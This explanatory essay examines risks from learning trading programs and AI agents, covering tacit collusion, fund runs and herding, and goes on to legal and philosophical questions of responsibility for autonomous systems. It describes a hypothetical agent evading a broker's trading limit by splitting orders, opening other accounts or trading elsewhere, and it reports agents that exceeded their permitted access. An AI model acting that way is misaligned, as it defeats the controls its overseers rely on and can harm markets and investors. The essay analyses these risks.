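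But somebody has to think of the right limit. Knight checked the orders entering its router but overlooked those leaving it, and Citigroup capped single orders but overlooked the basket as a whole. Both firms had added checks after earlier incidents, then failed in a slightly different way. Limits can also be too strict. If a limit blocks legitimate trades, the firm loses money and staff have a reason to loosen it, as they did at Citigroup during the pandemic. Regulators can pass on one firm's lessons to the others, as ESMA's briefing in effect does, but only for failures that have already happened.

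Exchange safeguards require less foresight because they respond to any large price move, whatever its cause. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges tried out a rule that halted trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule. These safeguards can miss smaller moves, such as the 4% fall after Citigroup's error, which would not have reached even the lowest threshold for a market-wide halt in the United States. Exchanges have good reason to set the thresholds high, because a halt stops honest buyers as well as faulty programs. The separate market-wide switches proposed for AI trading would face the same difficulty.

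A halt in one share gives people five minutes to find out what is wrong, and a market-wide halt gives them fifteen, but neither fixes the problem. Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its own router, longer than either halt lasts.

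## What changes when trading systems learn, interact and plan

In the Flash Crash, several firms' programs together worsened a fall in prices, although none of the firms had lost control of its own program. Programs that learn their own trading rules could make such results more common, because no person wrote the rules that interact in the market.

### How programs can learn to collude

Competitors collude when they limit competition so that all of them earn more, as when two shops agree to keep prices high. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs can reach the same result without an agreement. In their simulated market, reinforcement-learning programs traded on private information about an asset's worth. According to Aldridge and Krawciw's summary of the 2025 study, the programs kept their profits above the competitive level although they did not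 communicate and nobody had intended them to cooperate.

A hypothetical example shows the possible gain. A share trades at $100, and two programs each calculate that it is worth $101.20. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 1 cent, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 each | $100.60 | $18,000 each |
| 45,000 by one, 30,000 by the other | $100.75 | $20,250 and $13,500 |
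| 40,000 each | $100.80 | $16,000 each |

The two programs earn the most in total when each buys 30,000 shares. But either could earn $2,250 more by buying 45,000 while the other still buys 30,000. If each keeps adjusting its order to the other's, they settle at 40,000 each, the competitive result, and each earns $2,000 less than if both had bought 30,000.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified two ways learning programs avoid this loss. One is a price-trigger strategy. A program can't see its rival's order, but it can see the price, which stops at $100.60 if the rival holds back and reaches $100.75 if it doesn't. Suppose each program buys 30,000 shares as long as the price stops at $100.60, but buys 40,000 in each of the next two rounds if the price goes higher. Cheating then gains $2,250 once and loses $4,000 afterwards. No programmer has to write this rule, because a program that learns by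 trial and error can discover that large orders lead to lower profits in later rounds.

The other mechanism, over-pruning bias, comes from bad luck rather than a threat. Other people's orders also move the price, partly at random. If a burst of selling takes 60 cents off the share price, a program that bought 45,000 shares is $27,000 worse off, against $18,000 for one that bought 30,000. A program that tries the large order on a few bad days gives it a low score and stops using it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the score. A lucky result distorts the score for less time, because the program repeats the choice and soon learns what that choice usually earns. The programs may all stop placing large orders, and each then profits because the others' orders are smaller.

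Either way, collusion harms other investors. In the example, it moves the price only halfway to the share's true value, while competition would move it two-thirds of the way. Anyone who sells at the final price gets 20 cents a share less, and anyone who uses the price to judge the company learns less from it. Aldridge and Krawciw add that the market becomes less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price.

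It is uncertain how far this applies to real exchanges. The simulated programs learn against one another in a market whose rules stay the same, while real firms replace their programs and new competitors arrive. A price-trigger strategy also works only if the price reveals cheating, and heavy trading by others would hide it. Over-pruning needs no such signal, but a firm that noticed it would profit from making its own program test large orders more often. The study is good evidence that collusion without intent is possible, but not that it occurs on any exchange.

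If trading systems did learn to collude, firms' existing safeguards would probably miss it. Pre-trade limits would not block the systems' orders, which would be smaller than under competition. As Aldridge and Krawciw point out, a review of anyone's intentions would also find nothing. A regulator would have to compare many firms' trades with an estimate of how competing traders would have behaved, and the firms could dispute the estimate.

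Later simulations placed learning programs in a bubble, where an asset's price is far above its worth. Traders who know this normally sell, which brings the price down. In a 2026 study by Dou and colleagues, learning programs with imprecise information sometimes failed to coordinate, which kept prices steadier. In other market conditions, they learned to ride the bubble together instead of selling. In another study by Dou, the programs had planning modules and traded alongside traders who buy because the price has been rising. When there was a lot of this buying, the planning programs settled on strategies that created and then exploited bubbles. A program that considers only the next trade has no reason to start a bubble, but one that plans several trades ahead may buy to attract the buyers it will later sell to.

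### Why learning programs may run from a sound fund

Programs can also coordinate on a result that hurts all of them. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues set up a game in which AI investors decide whether to redeem their shares in a mutual fund (sell them back to the fund). Investors may redeem because the fund's investments are poor or because they expect others to redeem. If enough investors redeem for the second reason, a sound fund can fail.

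Some of the investors in the game were Q-learning programs. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a score for each action, its estimate of what the action will pay. After every attempt, it moves the score part of the way towards the result. For a single choice in each round, the rule is:

*new score = old score + α × (pay-off − old score)*

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher rate gives more weight to the latest result. In a game with several stages, the pay-off also includes the estimated value of the situation the action leads to.

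All the Q-learning investors redeemed, even when the fund was strong and they had no good reason to. None of the investors controlled by large language models redeemed from a strong fund. Anand and colleagues attribute the Q-learning investors' run on the fund to what psychologists call the hot stove effect, in which a learner that has been burned once avoids the stove for good, even when it is cold.

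In a hypothetical example, redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and nothing when the fund defaults. Staying averages 1.35, so it is the better choice. With a learning rate of 0.2, each default cuts the program's score for staying by a fifth. Even if that score starts at 1.5, the most that staying can pay, two defaults in a row lower it to 0.96, which is below the score for redeeming. The average wait for two in a row is only 110 rounds. The program then redeems every time and learns nothing more about staying unless it picks staying at random, and developers usually make random choices rarer as training goes on.

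Anand and colleagues contrast this run with the collusion that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found, because colluding programs gain from coordinating while the fund's investors lose. But the hot stove effect looks much like over-pruning. In both, the program stops trying an action after bad luck, so it never learns that the bad result was chance. This raised profits in one market and destroyed them in another, so a developer can't predict the result from the learning method alone.

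The language models caused a different problem. They reasoned from the prompt and had no memory of defaults to discourage them. When the fund was neither strong nor weak, economic theory allowed for either everyone staying or everyone redeeming, because each investor does best by doing what the others do. The models were identical and had the same instructions, but they made different predictions about what the others would do, and their choices became hard to anticipate.

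Anand and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to give each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund's condition. The models' beliefs then became more alike, and they took the same action. The Q-learning programs did not respond to such information. The remedy makes the models easier to predict, but it also increases the risk that investors all leave the fund on the same day.

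The experiment covers only one fund and one kind of decision. It compares programs that had encountered defaults with language models that had not, so the difference may come as much from experience as from design. Language models' choices can also depend on prompt details that should not matter, as when a limit on the length of its explanation stopped GPT-4.1 from overtaking a cyclist. A bank could not conclude from this experiment that its own language-model agent will behave steadily in a crisis.

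### When everyone's limits work

Runs of this kind are older than AI. In August 2007, one or more large funds that chose shares by mathematical rules had to sell in a hurry. Aldridge and Krawciw recount a finding by the economists Khandani and Lo that the losses spread to many other funds with similar holdings, although the funds were managed independently and connected only by the price of the shares.

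Suppose three funds hold the same shares. The first sells, and the price falls by 4%. The second has a rule to cut its holdings after a loss of 4%, so it sells too, and the price falls by another 4%. The loss now exceeds the third fund's limit of 7%, so it also sells. Each limit works as its risk manager intended and protects that fund from a bigger loss, but together they roughly triple the fall. Limits that would protect a firm from its own faulty program, as at Knight Capital, can still deepen a fall caused by many firms selling the same asset.

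*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) explains why AI might make firms react more alike. Hall is an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. He imagines a program called Val, a deep neural network that trades on the gap between an asset's price and its fair value. Val takes in more data than any human trader and makes more money, so investors move their capital to programs like it and the human traders leave. Prices become more accurate in ordinary times. But people disagree partly because each of them can take in only so much information, and their disagreement is one reason someone is usually willing to buy when others sell. Once firms settle on the best design for a program and feed it all the data it can read, they have little reason to pay for a different one.

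Hall compares this with the 1990s, when he was a young trader and firms were hiring mathematicians to copy LTCM, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. LTCM almost collapsed after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The comparison supports his point about crowding, but it also shows that clever people can crowd into the same trades without AI. Hall calls his expectation of crowding an intuition, and accepts that Val and similar systems might be as diverse as the traders they replace.

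Hall also describes a program that analyzes the flow of orders instead of fair value. If it predicts more selling, it will sell an asset that is already cheap and push the price further below fair value. Invisible changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it, as with the altered pictures of cars. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly turn a program's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". A supervisor would find it extremely hard to tell whether the program had made an error or detected something real.

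Firms may also react alike because they rent the same models. In a survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three suppliers accounted for 54% of the firms' relationships with providers of AI models, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). That figure covers every use of AI, including writing emails, so on its own it is weak evidence about trading. In a scenario described by Aldridge and Krawciw, a fund trades on a rented news-reading model, and the supplier updates it. The fund's trades change, but no alert goes off because no single part of its system is broken. If other funds rent the same model, their trades may change on the same day.

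### How much freedom firms give their agents

How urgent this is depends on what firms let their agents do. The two authorities published the survey on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the figures for the three more independent kinds of agent. The firm counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

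| Agents the firm has deployed | Share of full respondents | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Any, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out | 80% | 84 |
| Agents that act within set restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Agents with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

A firm may run several kinds of agent, so these groups can overlap. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments.

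The results cover only the firms that took part, not the whole British financial sector, and comparisons with the 2024 survey are risky because the respondents and the questions changed. The percentages also count each firm equally, whatever its size. The ten largest users ran 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of the most important ones, so a change of policy at two or three big banks could have a larger effect than the percentages would show.

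Other surveys give quite different figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is 58% of all the firms, against 2% with broad autonomy in the British survey. Much of the gap may come from different definitions of "autonomy". If it includes acting within set restrictions, the British figure is at least 46%, which is closer to 58%. A third survey, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52% of finance firms used agentic AI, according to Seers (2026).

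Agents are only part of the learning software in markets. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning programs account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Estimates that high usually cover all algorithmic trading, including programs with fixed rules, so the share traded by programs that learn could be much smaller. Still, the collusion and redemption experiments used reinforcement learning, and a firm can use that method without counting its program as an agent in a survey.

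Small investors are using AI too. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used it to help with investing. Research for the FCA found that a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million British adults, are likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they have set. The first figure includes asking a chatbot for advice and the second measures intention, so we can't tell from either how many people have let an agent run their brokerage account. Business Quarter reports that some financial firms have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, so institutions can still refuse these agents.

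The Financial Policy Committee worries that widespread use of agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. If agents moved £1,000 for each of those 11 million people on the same afternoon, the total would be £11 billion. Every agent might have done what its owner asked, such as moving savings to an account with a better rate.

### The Bank of England and the traders

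Hall presented his 2024 speech as a thought experiment about programs that did not yet exist. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by the reporter Les Commons, reports that in October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

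Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter of April 2026 (Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The committee was wrong about how much work the Bank was doing, but its criticism was more justified when it came to results, since in June Breeden was still asking whether new safeguards were necessary.

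In her June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic". A simple calculation supports her. The faulty program in the earlier example sends 1,000 orders a second, so if a person needs five seconds to approve an order, the firm would need 5,000 people to keep up. Those people might also approve orders without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did.

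Many firms agree with her. At meetings the Bank of England held in late 2025, participants said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). Firms save money when they need fewer people to approve decisions, so their agreement is not independent support. But the alternative they propose is a form of institutional control, and it has a better record in trading than human monitors.

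Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have an obvious interest in thinking so, but they also know which parts of the job are done by telephone. The survey supports their view for the present, since so few firms even plan to let agents execute trades.

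The traders' second reason applies better to some markets than others. A fund that wants to sell a large block of an obscure bond may need a dealer who knows who might buy it. Relationships matter much less in the market for large companies' shares, where programs already trade with each other in fractions of a second. Hall remembers competing early in his career to be the first to trade on new economic data, and says no sensible person now expects to profit that way. In areas like that, a learning program would replace another program that has already taken over a person's job.

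### Switches and simulated markets

Breeden raised the possibility of safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Anand and colleagues also suggest circuit breakers to slow investors who are pulling their money out.

This kind of switch suits a sudden fall better than the other problems, because nobody has to prove that a model is faulty before using the switch. A switch that stops only AI trading is harder to build, because it requires knowing which orders come from AI. The FCA plans to work on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, which might eventually make those orders identifiable. Stopping only the AI programs could also do harm if the buyers are among them. A learning program might also learn to sell early, before a likely halt, which would bring the fall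 forward.

Collusion would not trigger a circuit breaker. In the example with two programs, the price moves by 60 cents under collusion and would move by 80 under competition, so an exchange would see a calm market. The FCA is extending firms' incident-reporting duty to significant AI failures and near-misses, but a firm whose program earns more than it should by colluding has no failure to report.

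Another idea in Breeden's speech is to write public aims into a trading program's objective. A firm could reduce the program's reward whenever the program sells during a steep fall in prices. That might reduce herding, but a firm that did this alone would probably lose money to its rivals, so regulators would have to require it of every firm. If this penalty applies only after prices fall 5%, the program may learn to sell when they have fallen 4.9%.

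To find out which designs lead to herding, the Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In their Project Logos, agents built on language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. This lets researchers change one feature at a time, which nobody can do on a real exchange. They could run the simulation with every agent using the same model, then repeat it with a mix of models. The results will apply to real markets only to the extent that the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use, and firms have commercial reasons to keep their prompts and strategies secret.

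### Agents with an open range of actions

A robotaxi can only drive, and a conventional trading program can only send and cancel orders. A general-purpose agent may be able to search the web, write and run code, send emails and use other people's software.

Suppose a fund gives such an agent a brokerage account, an email address and a web browser, and tells it to reduce the fund's exposure to a falling share by the end of the day. The broker's pre-trade limit blocks the sale as too large. An ordinary execution algorithm would stop and raise an alert. The agent could split the order into smaller ones, apply for an account with a second broker, buy a contract that gains value when the share falls, or offer the shares to another fund by email. A good human trader might take some of these steps, but others would defeat the purpose of the limit. The first broker's software checks only the orders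 sent to that broker, so it would not detect trades made elsewhere.

For the fund, the agent's access matters more than how it reasons. If its only tool is a connection to the firm's own order checks, people can control it in much the same way as any other trading program, although its choices may be harder to predict. If it can run code it has written and reach the internet, nobody can list its possible actions in advance, which is the reason Mitchell and colleagues gave for stopping short of full autonomy. This seems to be a difference in kind, and it comes from the tools and permissions that people give the agent, whether or not the agent has agency in a philosophical sense.

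Firms already manage staff who have an open range of actions. A human trader could also open a second account or write to a rival. Firms restrict what traders can access, as they can with an agent, but they also rely on traders fearing the loss of their jobs or prison, and knowing without a written rule that some ways around a limit are unacceptable. An agent has no career to lose, and although it may have learned much about what is unacceptable from its training, a firm can't safely assume that it will act on that knowledge.

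AI companies' experience in 2026 gives some reason for caution. Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training went beyond what the companies had permitted and got into outside computer systems. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to control both single agents and the way several agents behave together.

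The pause shows that institutional control worked, but late. OpenAI could stop its own training, much as Waymo could keep its cars off the freeways, but it did so only after agents had acted outside their limits. A bank that rents an agent has less power than the company that built it. The bank can cut off the agent's access to its accounts, but it can't retrain the model and may find it hard to operate without the agent. Lewis Silkin reports that many firms in the October survey rated their cloud suppliers as critical and difficult to replace, and that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

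## Who answers when an autonomous system causes harm

A bank that rents an AI agent cannot retrain it, and the company that trained it may know little about how the bank uses it. If the agent makes a ruinous trade, each can reasonably say that the other was better placed to prevent it. Since 2004 philosophers have worried about a worse case, in which nobody could have prevented the harm and so nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

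### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with machines that do not learn. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could expect that. On this view, an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by telling the user what the machine will do. Matthias then argues in three steps:

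1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among different actions.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on. Its maker and its operator can no longer predict what it will do in a particular case, so they lack control over it.
3. Some harms result from what such a machine has learned. Nobody had enough control over those harms, so it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for them.

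One of his examples is a group of lifts that learn an office tower's traffic by trial and error. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts have changed their own settings since the sale. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the mistake is not an ordinary defect either. An engineer could not have found the problem by reading a list of what the lifts had learned, because a neural network contains no such list. She can only give it test cases and watch the results.

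Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) makes explicit the further premise that the machine itself cannot or will not be responsible.

The second step fits a trading program that keeps learning on a live exchange better than it fits a robotaxi. Waymo's engineers can't predict what the cars will do on every street, but they can test new software before they install it, and they know which version is on the road.

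Matthias considers the reply that makers can at least predict errors statistically. He says that knowing how 97% of lifts perform doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake, and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But it seems to help a good deal, because a company that expects one serious error in every million trips has chosen to run those trips, even though it can't know which one will go wrong. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point, though it may be the main one for someone the machine has injured.

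### Nyholm and Tigard

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that being unable to predict or directly control a machine doesn't remove the kind of control that responsibility requires. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that acts at random is responsible for the harm it does, even if they couldn't predict that harm.

Nyholm thinks self-driving cars are agents in a limited sense, because they pursue goals and follow rules. But they pursue other people's goals under other people's supervision, and they can't defend their conduct or respond to criticism of it. He compares this to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult who plans the robbery and gives the orders is responsible. A car and the people who direct it also act together, and the difficult question is which of those people bears the most responsibility.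 Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands roughly how it works. Owning the car or having a particular job can also make someone responsible.

Nyholm accepts that a real responsibility gap could appear if people completely lost control of a machine. His account has more trouble with a current case, the driver who supervises a car on "autopilot". He thinks it makes sense to hold that driver responsible, but drivers are poor supervisors of machines that usually work, and the carmaker decided to give them that job. Nyholm's own questions also point to the carmaker, because it chose how the car drives and can update it.

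In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) rejects the conclusion that Matthias draws from the third step. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace the harm to people, we can hold them responsible in the ordinary way. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame, then the demand that somebody be responsible is mistaken, and there is no gap. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) adds that someone may have good reason to take responsibility for a harm even if she would otherwise be free of blame, as parents do when they pay for a window that their child has broken.

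The second half of Tigard's argument is persuasive about blame, since nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when lightning strikes a house, even if the owner is angry. It is less persuasive when a robotaxi injures a cyclist, because a company put the car on the road to make money, and the cyclist still has medical bills even if she accepts that nobody deserves blame.

### Blame, liability, explanation and repair

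Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "responsibility". According to *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, some writers on the responsibility gap are asking who deserves punishment, while others are asking who has to explain and justify what happened. Suppose a carefully tested robotaxi hits a cyclist carrying a large mirror because the reflection confused its sensors, and nobody was careless.

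| Kind of responsibility | Question | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Did anyone act badly enough to deserve criticism or punishment? | Perhaps nobody |
| Legal liability | Whom can a court or regulator order to pay? | The company or its insurer, if the law doesn't require proof of carelessness |
| Duty to explain | Who must say what happened and why? | The company, which has the car's records |
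| Duty to repair | Who must help the victim and prevent a repeat? | The company, which can pay her and change the software |

So there may be a gap in blame but none in the other three. The law can also compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. Nyholm describes a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin to make everyone who uses automated cars pay into a fund, through insurance or a tax. All users impose the same kind of risk on others, and luck determines whose car crashes.

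In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, killing the man in the car. Tesla denied liability, stating that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but promised to make its sensors better at detecting vehicles in strong sunlight. Google, whose test car had hit a bus three months earlier, accepted some responsibility and also promised an update.

People who are harmed may go uncompensated even when someone else deserves blame. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA, reports that about 26% of British consumers trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice. Few realise that formal routes to redress will not apply. A saver who loses money on a chatbot's reckless advice might have good reason to blame its maker but find it hard to recover anything.

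Explaining a harm is harder than paying for it. Tigard borrows the philosopher David Shoemaker's idea that someone is answerable if she could say why she did one thing instead of another. An engineer may be able to show that the mirror changed how the software classified the cyclist, but that is a cause, and the car had no reason of its own to give. The company can still say why it released software with that weakness instead of testing it for another month, which is usually the explanation the cyclist needs.

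Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When a doctor can save only one of two patients, any choice leaves something to regret, and the doctor may feel guilty for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare people that guilt, but only if we don't look for someone else to blame. Even if it holds in hospitals, this argument supports at most a gap in blame, because the family of the patient who wasn't saved would still want to know how the machine chose.

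### The moral crumple zone

Blame may also fall on the wrong person more often than it falls on no one. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person who had little control over an automated system can be held responsible for a failure. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island, where early accounts emphasised the operators' errors over the misleading instruments.

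Chesterman's first questions about the Tempe crash were whether Uber, the operator, the software's maker, or nobody should be held responsible. Arizona's courts gave only a partial answer. In March 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

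Vasquez doesn't fit Elish's description perfectly. She had the means to stop the car and was not watching the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had removed other safeguards, including the second operator and the Volvo's own emergency braking, and only Vasquez was criminally charged. A backup driver gives prosecutors someone to charge other than the company and, as Chesterman remarks, satisfies "the legal fiction that there is a 'driver'".

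In April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In the Miami lawsuit that followed, Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

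In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury decided on 1 August 2025 that McGee was 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It assessed the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

*0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million*

Tesla therefore bore a third of the fault but owed about 74% of the $329 million in damages. The jury divided fault by how much it thought each side had contributed to the crash. Punitive damages are meant to punish a company's conduct and deter it from doing the same again, so they needn't match its share of the fault. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to appeal.

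McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. If the case had ended there, the driver alone would have answered for the crash, as Tesla's 2016 statement said he should. The jury found him mostly at fault but did not excuse the company. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and another jury may divide the fault differently, but it shows that ordinary product law can hold a driver and a manufacturer responsible for different parts of the same failure, much as Tigard would expect.

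The case also shows why the duty to explain needs separate enforcement. According to The Washington Post (2025), Tesla said it did not have important data from the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. Without that expert, the jury would have had weaker evidence for judging Tesla's share of the fault.

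### Naming the responsible party in advance

Courts divide fault after harm has occurred, but legislators can decide beforehand who will answer for it. For most of the history of motoring, they could assume that a vehicle had a driver, and Chesterman notes that the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have one. Newer laws divide the driver's duties among several parties.

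| Party | What the party answers for | What the party can change |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised company (UK) | How the car drives itself | The software and the conditions of use |
| User in charge (UK) | Driving after a request to take over, and matters such as insurance | The car's movements, once he takes over |
| Licensed operator (UK) | Overseeing trips that have no user in charge | Whether the car runs, and who helps it |
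| Holder of a driverless permit (California) | Traffic violations by its cars | The software and the service area |
| Senior manager (UK finance) | Taking reasonable steps in one area of the firm | Staff, budgets, testing and limits |

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The car must meet the standard of a careful and competent human driver. If it runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driving seat, the "user in charge", commits no offence. The regulator can instead order the authorised company to fix the problem, compensate people or pay a fine. If the car signals the user in charge to take over and he doesn't do so in the allowed time, he becomes responsible for the driving again.

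This arrangement addresses the moral crumple zone by protecting the human from prosecution for mistakes they had no duty to watch for. It also gives companies a duty to explain, and a company that withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information can commit a crime. Cruise left out this kind of information when it did not tell American regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

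The driver's protection depends on the car's request to take over. If the car gives a slow or confused driver too little time, he could be held responsible for the company's design. The authorities therefore have to set that time with slower drivers in mind.

Most of these rules are not yet in force. The government aims to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, but announced in June 2025 that it would allow pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026. A 2018 law already requires the insurer to pay the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to show why the software failed, and the insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault.

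California police had a simpler problem. They could not write a traffic ticket for a car without a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company, which must report it to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine, but it informs the DMV, which can suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise in October 2023, or restrict it, as it did with Waymo in November 2026. A record of repeated violations held by its licensing agency would matter much more to a company of Waymo's size than a $200 fine.

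Financial regulators in the UK can hold individual managers responsible for a firm's failures. Banks and many other firms must give each senior manager a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. When the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank properly supervised the supplier that built and ran the system.

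The same reasoning could apply to a manager whose firm rents an AI agent. She can't predict each of its trades, but she can find out whether anyone tested it, what limits it has and who can switch it off. According to Mills, none of the firms that contributed to the review wanted to change this approach to accountability. But Mills expects responsibility to become harder to trace as systems become more autonomous, especially where models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. A manager can hardly take reasonable steps to check an update the supplier hasn't told her about, although she can insist on a contract that requires the supplier to tell her.

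### Reading a program's mind in Singapore

Courts sometimes have to determine what someone was thinking, as well as who must pay. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what a trading program's owner knew about trades that no person had seen.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded with a market-making program. The programmer had set the program to sell ether, a digital currency, at a fallback price of 10 bitcoins each whenever it received too few orders to calculate a proper price. The fallback was about 250 times the market price. In April 2017 a mistake by Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of orders. Quoine's software wrongly classified some customers as unable to cover their borrowing and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2's program sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoins,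 for about 3,092 bitcoins.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Singapore law, a contract may be void if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knew. Quoine argued that anyone would have known a buyer paying 250 times the market price had made a mistake. But B2C2 traded through a program, which had no knowledge of its own, and no human at the company knew about the trades when they happened.

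Most of the judges looked instead at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from such a mistake. They found that neither was true. They also held that any mistake was about how the exchange would work, not the terms of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

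### If the program had learned the price

The majority's approach makes sense for B2C2's program because the program was deterministic, which means it always did the same thing in the same circumstances. A man had typed in the number 10, and a court could ask him why he chose it.

Suppose a different program learns by trial and error that asking for 10 bitcoins when orders are scarce occasionally earns a very large profit. Its developer chose profit as the reward and never thought about scarce orders. If a court considers only whether the developer had a guilty thought, it will find none, and the firm will keep the money. Matthias's second step is persuasive in this case because possibly no one has the knowledge that the legal test requires.

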